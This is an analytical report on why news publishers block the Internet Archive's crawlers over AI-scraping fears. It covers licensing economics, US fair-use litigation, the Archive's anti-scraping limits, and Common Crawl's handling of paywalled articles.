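On average, each homepage went from about 89 snapshots a day to about 11. Some homepages have gaps, even though eleven a day would be a decent record of a front page. The A.V. Club's *The Internet Archive has been archiving way less lately* repeats one of Nieman Lab's examples: the archive has no snapshot of Oregon Public Broadcasting's homepage from the day President Trump ordered the National Guard to Portland.

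Graham attributed the fall to "a breakdown in some specific archiving projects in May" and said that the Archive had since fixed the cause. Some pages saved after May 16, Graham added, were missing from the Wayback Machine only because the Archive had not yet built the indexes needed to display them. Graham is responsible for the service and was vague about what had broken, citing only "various operational reasons" to do with "resource allocation". But the pattern of missing pages supports the explanation. The A.V. Club reports gaps in the Archive's coverage of government websites over the same months. Blocking probably doesn't explain those gaps, since federal agencies have no articles to license to AI companies and the Archive had stopped consulting their robots.txt files years earlier. A sudden drop in mid-May across 100 sites with many different owners also looks more like a fault at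 the Archive than 100 separate decisions.

The effect of the blocks is hard to measure because USA Today Co. added its rules during 2025, the year of the breakdown. Comparing one of its papers' snapshots from early and late 2025 would mix the effects of the rules and the breakdown. A better comparison would follow papers with the rule and similar papers without it over the same dates. It would count saved articles as well as homepages, and leave out pages that readers saved by hand or that a library collected through Archive-It. It still couldn't include the *Des Moines Register*, which is excluded. The public can't see any snapshots of an excluded site, whether or not the crawler still visits, so only the Archive has the numbers for such sites.

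## Why do publishers say they block the Archive?

Several publishers have explained why they restrict the Archive. They all complain that it gives away copies of stories that they protect or sell on their own sites, but they differ on what harm those copies do and how much of the Archive's work they need to stop.

### What the publishers say

*The New York Times* makes the most serious accusation. In January 2026, a spokesperson said in a Nieman Lab article quoted by Techdirt that the Wayback Machine provides "unfettered access to Times content" without authorization, "including by AI companies". The word "including" suggests a wider objection, since people without a subscription can read snapshots too. Graham James, a spokesperson for the paper, later went beyond access and said AI companies were already using Times content on the Archive "in violation of copyright law to directly compete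 with us", according to The Next Web's *News publishers are blocking the Internet Archive’s Wayback Machine*. On this view, the *Times* pays for the reporting, an AI company takes the text without paying, and its chatbot then answers the question that would have brought a reader to the paper. As of May, no publisher had confirmed a case of this to Nieman Lab.

*The Guardian* describes its limits as a precaution. Its access logs showed that the Archive crawled the site often, and Robert Hahn concluded that the Archive's API would be an "obvious place" for AI companies to connect their machines. Using the API could save them much of the work of stripping menus and advertisements out of web pages. In Nieman Lab's *The Weekly Wrap* (2026), Hahn calls the Archive's staff "good citizens" whose work other people abuse.

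The *Financial Times* blocks all bots that try to copy its paywalled stories, including those from OpenAI, Anthropic, Perplexity and the Archive. This policy would make sense even without AI chatbots. Matt Rogerson, the paper's director of global public policy and platform strategy, says most of its stories are behind the paywall. The Wayback Machine therefore usually has only the free ones, which the paper meant for a wide audience anyway, as Pixel Envy notes.

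USA Today Co., which owns most of the sites in Nieman Lab's January count, told Nieman Lab that it was "safeguarding our intellectual property". Its chief executive, Mike Reed, described the broader policy in *TDAY Q3 2025 Earnings Call* (2025), when the company was still called Gannett. He said it was blocking more than 99% of verified AI bots that had no license, except Google's. In September 2025 it blocked 75 million bots, by which Reed presumably meant requests, and about 70 million of them came from OpenAI. The vast majority were for local stories.

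Reed was describing a general policy against unlicensed AI scraping, not a particular grievance against the Archive. That policy doesn't fully explain the company's rules, because the Archive isn't an AI company and someone had to add its crawlers' names to the robots.txt files of about 210 papers. By February 2026, according to MarketBeat, Reed claimed to block more than 99% of "verified and unverified" AI bots, again excluding Google's. That figure is harder to believe, because a company can't count the disguised bots it fails to notice.

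Nicholas Thompson, the chief executive of *The Atlantic*, explained the magazine's block in an April 2026 video, which the Internet Archive quotes in its own FAQ. He called the Wayback Machine "an amazing resource" but said that anything on it would reach the big AI companies and also "everybody who's building some kind of subsidiary AI". A publisher can negotiate with a handful of large developers, or sue them, but it has little hope of even identifying thousands of small ones.

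For Alden Global Capital's two chains, the closest thing to an explanation is an editorial that Alden ran in more than 60 of its daily papers in July 2025. The editorial attacked OpenAI and other developers for training on news without paying for it, and concluded that asking permission and paying fairly was "the right, just and American thing to do". Deck and Tameez quote it as background to the chains' rules but report no statement from Alden about the Archive.

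McClatchy and Advance Local appear to have given no public explanation. Both have gone to court over AI, which suggests that they share Alden's view of it but doesn't establish why they disallowed the Archive's crawler. Advance Local is the lead plaintiff in a case against the AI developer Cohere (ChatGPT Is Eating the World, *Copyright Suits v. AI Cos*, 2026). *Judge Upholds Copyright in AI Training Case*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, lists McClatchy among the publishers with AI lawsuits.

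Mark Graham, replying for the Archive in Techdirt's *Preserving The Web Is Not The Problem. Losing It Is* (2026), called the publishers' concerns "understandable, but unfounded". He thinks the danger comes from how outsiders use the Archive's interfaces, which the Archive can limit, and not from its crawler saving pages. *The Guardian*'s arrangement follows much the same logic, but a publisher who doubts that the Archive's limits will hold has less reason to accept it.

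### Paywalls, search traffic and AI crawlers

A news site earns most of its online income from advertising and subscriptions, and both depend on readers visiting the site. Google copies a newspaper's pages, lists them in its search results and sends some searchers to the newspaper. But an AI service can copy the same pages and answer the searcher's question itself, so the searcher may never need to visit the site.

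USA Today Co., the largest blocker, is under pressure from falling traffic and digital advertising revenue. Its unique visitors fell 7.7%, from 195 million in the first quarter of 2025 to 180 million a year later, according to Digiday's *USA Today Co.’s AI licensing deals drive ‘notable’ revenue in Q1*. The next quarter was worse, as the title of PPC Land's *USA Today Co loses 22 million monthly unique visitors in one quarter* indicates. Digital advertising revenue in its main US media business fell 11% in that quarter, to $66.9 million.

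The company's executives attributed the "modest" fall in page views on local sites in the first quarter mainly to fewer readers coming from Google Discover, a feed of suggested stories, and to the company showing its paywall to more visitors. Kristin Roberts, who runs the media business, said Google's AI-written search summaries had only a small effect on advertising compared with the changes to Discover.

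The company chose to accept some of the loss. Its finance chief, Trisha Gosser, said a stricter paywall was "the right trade off" because the company wanted more revenue from each reader. The company's 1.5 million digital-only subscribers brought in $45.9 million in the first quarter of 2026, up 6.2% from a year earlier. The more a publisher depends on subscriptions, the more revenue it can lose to a free copy elsewhere. Some paywalls send the whole article to every visitor and only cover it on the screen, so a crawler can save text meant only for subscribers.

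Publishers also complain that AI crawlers take many pages and send back few readers. Digiday cites DataDome, a cybersecurity company, which found that AI crawlers' share of its customers' verified bot traffic rose from 2.6% in January 2025 to more than 10.1% that August. DataDome detected nearly 1.7 billion requests from OpenAI's crawlers in one month.

USA Today Co. had more than a billion page views a month in the quarter when it refused those 70 million OpenAI requests, so it refused at most seven requests for every 100 page views. A refused crawler may try the same page again, which would inflate the number of refusals. To judge whether the exchange was fair, we would also need to know how many readers came from ChatGPT.

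Digiday reports that some search specialists at publishers had seen growing traffic from AI services and asked their colleagues not to block the crawlers. Google is even harder to block. Reed made an exception for it and complained that publishers have little control over how it uses unlicensed content. But the Archive's crawler brings a newspaper neither subscribers nor license fees, so the people who manage the company's revenue lose nothing they can measure by blocking it.

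### What a free copy does to the price of a license

A buyer's other options limit what a seller can charge. Suppose an AI developer thinks the *Millbrook Courier*'s old stories are worth $50,000 for training. If the *Courier* is the only source, it can ask for nearly that much. If the developer can get most of the same stories from a third party for $10,000, including the work of cleaning them up and the risk of a lawsuit, it has little reason to pay the *Courier* much more than that, though it might pay something extra for a complete and accurate set.

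Publishers already have such licenses to protect. Axios' *NYT reaches AI licensing deal with Amazon* (2025) describes the scope of that agreement, and DeepLearning.AI's *The New York Times forbids the use of its work* reports an earlier deal between the newspaper and Google. USA Today Co. has announced three licensing deals.

| Publisher and buyer | Date | Known terms | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
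| *The New York Times* and Google | February 2023 | Around $100 million for use of Times content in search results, with no reported agreement on AI training | *The New York Times forbids the use of its work* |
| *The New York Times* and Amazon | May 2025 | Summaries and short excerpts in products such as Alexa, plus model training; covers news, the cooking app and The Athletic, but not Wirecutter | Axios |
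| USA Today Co. and Perplexity | Full launch October 2025 | Timed with the launch of Perplexity's Comet browser | Gannett |
| USA Today Co. and Microsoft | October 2025 | A pilot marketplace that pays publishers when Microsoft's Copilot draws on their stories | Gannett |
| USA Today Co. and Meta | Late 2025 | Several years, new and archival content | MarketBeat |

AI licensing income is significant but uneven. USA Today Co. reports it together with syndication and some other digital income. This combined income grew 125.6% year over year in the first quarter of 2026, to $33.75 million, or about 13% of the company's digital revenue, then fell to $20.4 million in the second quarter. The published growth rates imply an increase of about $19 million from a year earlier in the first quarter, but only about $3 million in the second. Reed had warned investors that this income would be "lumpy".

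How much the Wayback Machine could hurt these sales depends on what the publisher is selling. Reed expects current news to become more valuable than old stories, because a developer needs the old ones only once to train a model. A service that answers questions about today's council vote needs the story at once, so a snapshot that appears hours later is a poor substitute. Reed also hopes to sell old newspapers that the company is now digitizing. The Wayback Machine has no snapshots of stories that have existed only on paper or film, so it doesn't compete with those either.

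That leaves the stories that newspapers have put online since the 1990s. The Meta agreement includes archival content, and the Wayback Machine is most likely to duplicate the web-era part. If the company is worried about the value of its back catalog, that would help explain why it went as far as excluding the *Des Moines Register*.

Publishers worry about other third parties besides the Archive. In June 2026, US digital publishers told Common Crawl to stop copying their sites and delete the copies it had (Tobitt, 2026, *US publishers tell Common Crawl to stop scraping and delete archive*). Two weeks later, the British news industry backed a proposed law against bots that disguise themselves. *UK news industry backs law to stop deceptive AI scraping* (Tobitt, 2026) refers to a "$1bn" market in the content such bots collect. Developers who buy from that market can get a publisher's content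 without a license from the publisher or access to the Wayback Machine.

### Where US law stands

The legal risk in the *Courier* example is hard to estimate because American courts haven't settled whether training on copyrighted work requires permission. Developers rely on fair use, which judges decide by weighing the purpose of the copying, the nature of the original work, the amount copied and the effect on the market for the original. Judges are more likely to find fair use if the copying serves a new purpose, which lawyers call a transformative use, and less likely if it takes customers away from the original.

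In June 2025, two federal judges in California ruled on AI training in lawsuits brought by book authors. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, the court held that training a language model on books was fair use but that building a general library from pirated copies was not. According to Contreras (2026), a law professor at the University of Utah, the judge in *Kadrey v. Meta* thought such training would usually be unlawful but ruled for Meta because the authors' lawyers had argued the case poorly. Other AI companies could therefore lose similar cases. Both judges limited their decisions to the evidence before them, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Courts Limited AI Training Fair-Use Rulings to Case Records* (2026).

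Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement of *Bartz* received final approval in July 2026. The sum is a poor guide to what a newspaper could win, although Mills (2026), in *AI Training Fair Use Blocked Where Licensing Markets Exist*, treats it as a benchmark for developers that train on unlicensed material. Anthropic faced liability because it had kept pirated books, and stories on a newspaper's own public site aren't pirated copies. The same court had already accepted the training itself.

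The first appeals court decision on AI training, issued on September 29, 2026, went against the developer. ROSS Intelligence, a legal research startup, had trained a rival search tool on summaries from Westlaw, Thomson Reuters' legal database. The Third Circuit, whose territory includes Pennsylvania and New Jersey, held that copyright protected 2,243 of these summaries, known as headnotes, and that ROSS had not made fair use of them. *Fair Use Looks Past the Model* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that ROSS had already shut its platform in 2021 because of the cost of the case.

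Lawyers disagree about how far the ruling reaches. Madigan (2026), in *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*, gives the reading of the Copyright Alliance, which represents copyright owners. Authors Alliance, in *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026), calls the decision a disservice to fair use and argues that the judges misapplied the merger doctrine, under which copyright doesn't protect wording when there are very few ways to express an idea. Mills goes furthest, reporting that training is not fair use wherever a market for licenses exists or is emerging. That is too broad, because the court distinguished ROSS's search tool from generative AI, and in November Williams (2026), in *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training*, still described the main question as unsettled.

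Even so, the ruling helps explain the wording of the *Times*'s statement. ROSS lost after copying a company's work to build a product that competed with it. James, the *Times* spokesperson, says that AI companies use the paper's stories "to directly compete with us", which is the kind of harm that counts against fair use.

The case that matters most to the publishers in Nieman Lab's count is in New York, where Judge Sidney Stein is hearing the combined suits against OpenAI and Microsoft. The plaintiffs include *The New York Times* and both Alden chains. According to *Authors, OpenAI File for Summary Judgement In New York Infringement Case* (Cader, 2026), all the parties asked for summary judgment, a ruling without a trial, in September 2026. In October, the Copyright Alliance (2026) filed a brief for the plaintiffs, arguing that a healthy market in AI training licenses already exists and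 that the court should count damage to that market. The Third Circuit's ruling doesn't bind a New York court, though the judge may find it persuasive.

Some case law also supports OpenAI and Microsoft. In February, law firm Morrison Foerster's *AI Trends for 2026 Copyright Litigation* (2026) described judges as moving towards a consensus that training a general-purpose model is "highly transformative". It predates the ROSS appeal, but that appeal concerned a specialized tool and may not change the trend.

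The uncertainty gives publishers a reason to block now. If the courts decide that training on news requires a license, a publisher can demand payment wherever the developer found the text, and the Archive's copy makes less difference to the price. If they decide that training is fair use, a developer with a free copy may owe nothing, and the publisher can charge only for what nobody else can supply. Blocking is partly a way to protect publishers in case they lose in court. The Next Web suggests a simpler reason, that publishers found the courts too slow and chose a "faster, blunter option" in the meantime.

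Blocking the Archive may also help publishers make a separate legal claim. Mills reports that Canadian news publishers who sued Anthropic in October 2026 accuse it of getting around technical protections, which US law treats as distinct from copying. This claim would presumably be harder to make against a developer that took a story from the Wayback Machine, because the developer would never have encountered the newspaper's own defenses.

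### Is blocking mainly about bargaining power?

A cynical reading is that publishers care less about protecting their stories than about charging more for them. USA Today Co. fits this reading best. On the earnings call where he announced the Microsoft deal, Reed presented bot blocking, alongside licensing, as part of the company's "AI content monetization strategy". The company added the Archive's crawler names to its robots.txt files in 2025, the year it signed with Perplexity, Microsoft and Meta. In February, Reed said the company intended to earn money from AI mainly through licensing rather than visits from AI services.

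Reddit provided a precedent outside the news business when it announced in 2025 that it would block the Archive. Techdirt's Mike Masnick says Reddit did this because it wants to sell the same user conversations to AI companies.

The *Times* has also licensed its journalism to Amazon for model training while suing OpenAI for training without a license, so it can't object to AI training as such. This doesn't make its complaint insincere, because James objected to use "without our permission", and a company can consistently license its work to one company and sue another for using it without permission. The *Times* negotiated with OpenAI in 2023, before the suit, but the talks broke down.

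Bargaining explains other publishers' blocking less well. The *Financial Times* applies its rule to every bot that tries to access paywalled pages, and it would need that rule to protect subscriptions even if it never sold a license. Thompson's worry about small developers is partly about lost fees, but most of those developers would probably never have bought a license from *The Atlantic*. For McClatchy and Advance Local, we have lawsuits and robots.txt rules but no stated reason, so attributing USA Today Co.'s strategy to them would be a guess.

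Whether publishers later unblock the Archive would help to separate their motives. A publisher that mainly wanted leverage should be willing to let the Archive back in once it had sold the rights it hoped to sell, or once it was sure that no developer could copy from the Wayback Machine. USA Today Co.'s papers were still counted among the sites blocking the Archive in May 2026, after all three deals. Reed was still talking to other buyers, so this is consistent with the bargaining explanation but doesn't prove it.

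Meredith Broussard, a data journalist and professor at New York University, told Deck and Tameez that people have been having this fight with the Internet Archive since it began, because the Archive holds to an old idea that information should be free, while copyright owners have other priorities. She said AI companies set off "the latest skirmish in a very old battle", and that publishers have become more protective because their profits have shrunk.

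The record supports much of this. The *Times* disallowed ia_archiver in 2021, a year before ChatGPT appeared, and its complaint about "unfettered access" would apply to human readers too. But an old disagreement about free access doesn't explain why USA Today Co. waited until 2025 to disallow the Archive's crawlers on its papers' sites. By then AI companies had begun paying for news. J. Emory Parker, a data editor at the health news site Stat, thought the January blocks "absolutely" sucked but were "rational", because AI scraping had broken the informal understanding that let projects like the Archive copy the web.

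## Have AI companies taken news from the Wayback Machine?

At least one AI company has published a program that downloads news from the Wayback Machine. In September 2015, DeepMind, a London company that Google had bought the previous year, posted a small project called *rc-data* on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The project, titled *Question Answering Corpus*, turns stories from CNN and the *Daily Mail* into reading tests for AI systems. According to its instructions, one command "will download news articles from the Wayback Machine".

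Both outlets summarized their stories in a few bullet points, which the researchers turned into fill-in-the-blank questions. If the collection had included the *Courier*, the researchers might have removed "Millbrook" from the bullet point "Millbrook council votes to close fire station", and the AI system would have had to work out the missing name from the story. The full collection contained about 312,000 stories and 1.4 million questions.

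DeepMind's researchers may have gathered their own copies from the live sites and used the Wayback Machine only for the public release. Its snapshots don't change, so everyone who runs the program should get the same text. The work was research on reading comprehension, years before chatbots competed with newspapers for readers. Still, an AI company wrote software to fetch hundreds of thousands of news stories from the Wayback Machine to train and test AI. By April 2024, GitHub users had made 247 copies of the project. Neither side in the present dispute seems to have mentioned the project.

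### What the newspapers have shown

*The Guardian* has not documented any case of an AI company scraping its pages through the Wayback Machine, according to the January article quoted in Techdirt. Andrew Deck told the radio program Marketplace Tech that many publishers acted because they feared proxy scraping (taking a publisher's content from a third party that holds a copy), but that none could point to a particular AI company.

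*The New York Times* is the exception. Its spokesperson said outright that its content on the Archive "is being used by AI companies". The fuller statement, in *Why news publishers are blocking AI from accessing internet archives* (Lahiri, 2026), doesn't name a company, a date or an article. No court filing that backs the claim has come to light, though parties to such lawsuits often file evidence under seal. Several weeks later, Deck and Tameez wrote in Nieman Lab that no publisher had confirmed a case to them, so they evidently didn't treat the statement as confirmation. Lahiri's article, published by Euronews, states as fact that AI companies are training models on the Archive's contents, but it doesn't name a company either.

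The lack of confirmed cases is weaker evidence than it may seem, because publishers would probably have little evidence of proxy scraping even if it were happening. A newspaper's server records visits to the newspaper's own site. If a scraper copies the fire station story from the Wayback Machine, the request goes to the Archive and doesn't appear in the *Courier*'s logs. *The Guardian*'s logs recorded the Archive's visits, but not who later read the snapshots.

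### Reddit's accusation

Reddit, the discussion site, went further than any newspaper when it told The Verge in August 2025 that it had caught AI companies scraping its data from the Wayback Machine, according to Peters in *Reddit will block the Internet Archive*. Reddit would now let the Archive save only its homepage, not individual posts, comments or user profiles. A saved homepage shows which posts were popular on a given day but not what people wrote under them.

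Reddit spokesperson Tim Rathschmidt used more cautious wording than "caught". beSpacific's *Reddit will block the Internet Archive* quotes him as saying "we've been made aware of instances where AI companies violate platform policies" and "scrape data from the Wayback Machine". Like newspapers, Reddit can't see the Archive's logs, so "made aware" presumably means that someone told Reddit or that it recognized its posts somewhere they shouldn't have been. Reddit didn't say which, and it didn't name the companies or give the dates, the number of pages or the method.

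News reports differed in how far they accepted Reddit's claim. Belanger (2025) wrote in *Reddit blocks Internet Archive to end sneaky AI scraping* that Reddit had "allegedly" caught the firms, while SiliconANGLE (2025) wrote in *Reddit says its blocking the Internet Archive to stop sneaky AI scrapers* that Reddit had "reportedly found evidence". Neither described the evidence.

Reddit has a commercial reason to make the accusation, since it licenses its posts to OpenAI and Google, as *New age of internet censorship* explains. But it has also sued SerpApi, which collects Google's search results and resells them in a form programs can use. Mike Masnick describes the suit in a podcast transcribed in the Internet Archive's *Wayback Machine Director*. Reddit objects that AI companies get its posts this way without licensing them from Reddit. The suit makes it more plausible that AI companies look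 for copies held by third parties, though it isn't evidence about the Archive.

I give Reddit's statement more weight than the *Times*'s because Reddit at least referred to particular instances. Its statement concerns forum posts rather than news, but the Wayback Machine serves both in the same way, so a program that can fetch an archived Reddit thread can also fetch an archived news story, unless the Archive has added special limits for that publisher.

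### The Archive in an old training dataset

Lahiri also reports that "much of" the Archive's data has turned up in important AI training datasets. The usual example is C4, a collection of web text assembled by Google and used to train Google's T5 and the first version of Facebook's LLaMA. The Washington Post (2023) found the Archive among the roughly 15 million websites in C4, which it ranked by how much text each supplied.

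C4, at least, can't have included "much of" the Archive. Tietze (2023), in *Website Rank in Common Crawl's C4 AI Dataset*, looked up several sites with the Post's search tool and found that washingtonpost.com, ranked 11th, supplied 55 million tokens (words or short pieces of text), or 0.04% of the total. That implies a total of around 140 billion tokens, which would fit in less than a terabyte as plain text. The Archive holds 210,000 terabytes, and although much of that is video, sound and images, C4 could have included only a very small fraction of its text.

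Google built C4 from a crawl that Common Crawl made in April 2019, filtering out duplicates, gibberish and pages with words on a list of obscenities. The Archive's pages therefore reached Google through another nonprofit's crawler, which had presumably followed links to them. Google didn't need to visit the Wayback Machine or know that its pages were in the collection.

The Archive's presence in C4 also doesn't establish that the dataset contained archived news. The Wayback Machine has snapshots of personal homepages, shop catalogs and government reports as well as newspapers, and the Post counted text by website without sorting the Archive's pages by subject. A researcher with the full dataset could count the archived newspaper stories by checking the snapshots' addresses. C4 did contain plenty of news from the publishers' own sites. *The New York Times* ranked fourth overall and *The Guardian*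 seventh, and the *Chicago Tribune* was among the top ten news sites.

C4 is evidence that pages from the Archive have ended up in training data, but it doesn't show what developers collect today. The data is more than seven years old, and even GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, started from up to 40 times as much scraped web text, according to the Post.

### The 2023 outage

On a Sunday in May 2023, someone used 64 machines rented from Amazon Web Services to request tens of thousands of files per second from the Internet Archive. The Desk's *Scrapers briefly cause outage at Internet Archive* reports that the site went down for about an hour. Engineers blocked the machines' addresses, but a second wave of requests a few hours later took the site down for another hour.

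The Archive first blamed an "AI company harvesting Internet Archive texts at an extreme rate", but then wrote that the culprit "may not have been an AI company, maybe just an eager user". Mark Graham told Nieman Lab that the Archive eventually got in contact with "them" and that they apologized, stopped and made a donation, according to a passage quoted in a reader's comment on Graham's Techdirt article. The use of 64 machines and the donation suggest an organization more than an individual.

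The files were text that software had extracted from scanned pages, such as those of books, not snapshots of websites, so the outage is no evidence that anyone took news from the Wayback Machine. It does show that somebody wanted the Archive's text enough to return after being blocked. These scrapers were easy to detect because they made so many requests from so few addresses that the whole site failed. A program that requested a page every few seconds wouldn't have drawn the same attention.

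### How the Archive limits scraping

A program copying a newspaper from the Wayback Machine must get the stories' addresses and then request their snapshots. The Archive's defenses make both steps harder.

A scraper could use the Wayback Machine's list of a site's saved addresses to find pages to copy. Graham says in the podcast that the Archive has disabled this feature for certain publishers at their request, including *The New York Times*. A scraper could still compile a list by following links from archived homepages, or use a list from elsewhere, as DeepMind's program did.

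The quickest way to get the stories themselves would be to download the large files in which the Archive stores its crawls. These are generally not open to the public, although the Archive offers researchers bulk access to a collection of government material. Everyone else has to open snapshots one at a time through what Graham calls the "thin straw" of the Wayback Machine, which is slow but may be fast enough. At one page every four seconds, a single machine could fetch 312,000 pages, the number in DeepMind's collection, in about two weeks.

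The Archive uses rate limits to cap how many requests a visitor can make in a given time. It also filters and monitors traffic and tries to detect visitors that aren't human. It works with outside companies such as Cloudflare, which handles traffic for many websites and can recognize some bots from their behavior on other sites. Graham writes that staff "actively respond to new scraping patterns as they emerge", so they evidently see scraping attempts.

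Robert Hahn, quoted in Pixel Envy, concedes that the Wayback Machine is "less risky" than the APIs because archived pages take extra work to clean up. That work wouldn't stop a large AI developer, since Google also had to clean up raw web pages to make C4.

The Archive's terms of use also permit people to use its collections only for scholarship or research, as Graham told Deck and Tameez. The terms give the Archive grounds to complain about a commercial scraper it has identified, but they don't stop the scraper from loading pages. A developer might also argue that building a model is research.

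On January 12, 2026, the robots.txt file for archive.org disallowed no crawlers, including those of the major AI companies, and contained the invitation "Please crawl our files", according to Nieman Lab's text as quoted by the same Techdirt reader. The invitation doesn't necessarily cover the snapshots, which are at a separate address, web.archive.org. Still, a publisher told that the Archive works hard to keep AI scrapers out could reasonably ask why it doesn't at least use the file to turn away the AI crawlers that obey robots.txt.

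### Are the publishers' fears "unfounded"?

The Archive has repeated Graham's word "unfounded", for example in *Wayback Machine Director Pushes Back on AI Scraping Fears Driving Archive Blocks*. In its FAQ on the blocks, it attributes the judgment to Deck: "those concerns are unfounded, explains journalist Andrew Deck". The quotation that follows doesn't support this. Deck said that publishers had no direct evidence of scraping, which leaves open whether any took place.

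In the podcast, Graham was more careful, saying that there was "very little, if any, evidence" of a threat and that the Archive's measures "reduce if not eliminate" bulk access. That version is easier to defend than "unfounded", which is too strong because Reddit has vaguely reported instances and a competent scraper would be hard to detect.

Suppose a developer wants those 312,000 pages and pays for a residential proxy service, which sends each request through a different household's internet connection. Spread over 10,000 homes, that is about 31 pages per home. A rate limit that counts requests from each address would be unlikely to stop this, because the traffic would look like thousands of people each reading a few dozen old pages. The Archive could look for other clues, such as many new visitors with the same browser settings, but the developer can vary those too.

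Other libraries and museums have had similar trouble with bots. *Are AI Bots Knocking Cultural Heritage Offline*, a 2025 report on a survey of institutions with online collections, found that some bots identified themselves while others tried to hide where they came from. Respondents screened visitors by network address, location and user agent. Some of these defenses seemed to work, but few respondents were confident that they would last. An anonymous website operator commenting on Techdirt said that AI crawlers got around each new block by moving to cloud services, commercial proxies and then residential ones. The operator said they had never blocked the Internet Archive, "because they're not the problem".

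The Archive can best determine how much of this happens on the Wayback Machine, because its servers receive the requests. It could publish how many automated requests for news snapshots it refuses and which networks they come from, without identifying any reader. Publishers would learn far more from these figures than from the word "unfounded", although the figures would miss the best-disguised scrapers.

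### When the limits stop people

Stricter limits can also lock out human readers. In February 2026 another anonymous commenter on Techdirt complained of being locked out of the Archive for 15 minutes after viewing two articles, and then indefinitely after viewing one more. The commenter said that some lockouts had lasted two hours, that the site offered no puzzle for visitors to prove they were human, and that the restrictions made serious research impossible.

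We can't tell from one unverified complaint how common this is, and the Archive may have loosened the limits since. Saving pages is subject to a separate limit. In a January 2026 Hacker News discussion of *Inside The Internet Archive's Infrastructure*, a user trying to preserve a website posted an error message showing a limit of 15 addresses a minute. Another user replied that the limit is higher for people who log in.

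The residential proxy example shows why the Archive can't easily avoid such complaints. To catch a scraper that takes 31 pages from each address, it would have to set the limit below 31, and a historian tracing a council dispute through old newspapers could open that many in a morning. Students who share a university's network address could reach the limit together even if each read only a few pages.

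## Would blocking the Archive keep news out of AI training?

A developer can train a model on the *Courier*'s fire station story without using the Wayback Machine. The text can enter a training dataset in at least six ways, and blocking the Archive directly affects only one of them.

| Route | How the story gets into the dataset | Does blocking the Archive close it? |
|---|---|---|
| Direct crawling | An AI company's crawler copies the page from the *Courier*'s site | No |
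| Common Crawl | The nonprofit's crawler copies the page and publishes it in a bulk file | No |
| Search indexes | A search engine copies the page, and AI companies get the text from the search engine | No |
| Reposts and syndication | Another site runs the story or quotes it at length | No |
| Licensed feeds | The *Courier* sells its stories to a developer | No |
| Wayback Machine | A scraper copies the snapshot | For new stories, if the Archive's crawler obeys the rule or can't get in; old snapshots stay unless the Archive excludes the site |

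The routes can also connect. For example, pages from the Archive reached Google's C4 through Common Crawl. A newer dispute concerns search indexes. According to Law360's *News Orgs Say Brave Is 'Dealer' For Scraped Content*, *The New York Times* and a group of regional papers accuse Brave Software, which runs a search engine, of selling scraped news to leading AI developers as training data.

News can also reach AI training through licensing, which lets publishers choose which AI companies get their stories. In *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases*, Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025) found that *The Wall Street Journal*, *The Washington Post* and *Le Monde* permitted OpenAI's crawlers but disallowed other popular AI crawlers. They attribute the exception to licensing agreements.

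### What Common Crawl publishes

Common Crawl has copied web pages since 2007 with a crawler called CCBot. It publishes a new collection of 1 billion to 4 billion pages every few weeks. The June 2026 release includes three types of files, according to Foppiano (2026), an engineer at the foundation. WARC files hold the pages as the servers sent them, WAT files hold data about the pages, such as their links, and WET files hold only the text. An index gives the address of every page, and anyone can download the files.

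Common Crawl is much closer than the Wayback Machine to what *The Guardian*'s Robert Hahn feared. A developer can download a whole release at once, with the text already separated from the page's code, instead of requesting snapshots one at a time. OpenAI used it this way for GPT-3. Tobitt notes that, according to the *Times*'s lawsuit, Common Crawl made up 60% of that model's training mix. Other organizations have filtered the releases into more than 50 datasets, including C4 and FineWeb, which people have downloaded tens of millions of times.

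Of the 241 sites in Nieman Lab's January count, 240 disallowed this bigger supplier as well.

### *The Atlantic*'s investigation

In November 2025 the journalist Alex Reisner reported in *The Atlantic* that Common Crawl's files contained millions of paywalled articles, including some from *The Economist*, the *Los Angeles Times*, *The Wall Street Journal*, *The New York Times* and *The Atlantic*. PPC Land's *Common Crawl supplies paywalled content to AI companies despite publisher objections* explains that Common Crawl's crawler, CCBot, saves the full text because it doesn't run the browser code that many paywalls use to hide a story.

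Reisner also looked into what happened when publishers asked Common Crawl to remove their stories. The *Times* asked in July 2023, and that November a spokesperson said the paper was pleased that Common Crawl had complied. Many *Times* articles were still in the files two years later. The Danish Rights Alliance, which represents publishers, asked in July 2024, and in December Common Crawl's lawyer wrote that it had removed about 50% of the material. Other publishers heard that removal was 50%, then 70%, then 80% complete. Yet none of the content files appeared to have changed since 2016. (Common Crawl has added many files since then, so this presumably means that nobody had altered a file after publishing it.)

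Publishers who checked Common Crawl for their own stories could easily have been misled. The search tool on its website showed "no captures" for nytimes.com in every crawl from 2013 to 2022, although most of those crawls contained *Times* articles. The tool gave similar false results for more than 1,000 other domains. At least one publisher had used it and believed that its stories were gone.

Rich Skrenta, the foundation's executive director, replied the same day in *Setting the Record Straight* (2025). He denied lying to publishers and wrote that CCBot obeys robots.txt, doesn't log in to sites and doesn't go "behind paywalls". He said the foundation can't edit a published file without breaking its integrity. When a publisher asks for removal, the foundation leaves the pages out of later crawls and makes the old copies inaccessible through its public tools. By his account, the files may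 still contain pages for which the index shows "no captures".

Reisner and Skrenta seem to be describing the same event, in which CCBot requests a page and the server sends the full text. They disagree about whether that counts as going behind a paywall. A publisher could prevent it by checking for a subscription before its server sends the story. Skrenta concedes most of what Reisner found about removal, since the old stories are still in the files and the search tool hides them. A publisher whose contact at Common Crawl had written "removed" had good reason to expect more than stories hidden from search.

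Reisner also questioned the foundation's independence because OpenAI and Anthropic each gave it $250,000 in 2023. Skrenta says such donations cover a small fraction of its needs and give donors no say over what it collects or removes.

Publishers have pressed harder since then. In April 2026 the News/Media Alliance, a trade association, wrote to Common Crawl on behalf of 20 publishers that had opted out, including CNN, NBC and USA Today, according to Bloomberg's *News Organizations Push Back Against Web Archive Used For AI* (2026). The Alliance also wanted Common Crawl's terms to prohibit using the repository for AI, MediaPost reports. Common Crawl's opt-out registry now lists more than 900 news websites under the Alliance's entry. Digital Content Next, another trade body, went further in a cease-and-desist letter in June, arguing that "copyright law is not an opt-out regime".

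An opt-out applies only to later crawls. If CCBot copied a *Courier* story in 2019, the copy is probably still in a public file, even if the paper's robots.txt blocks CCBot today.

### Do AI crawlers obey robots.txt?

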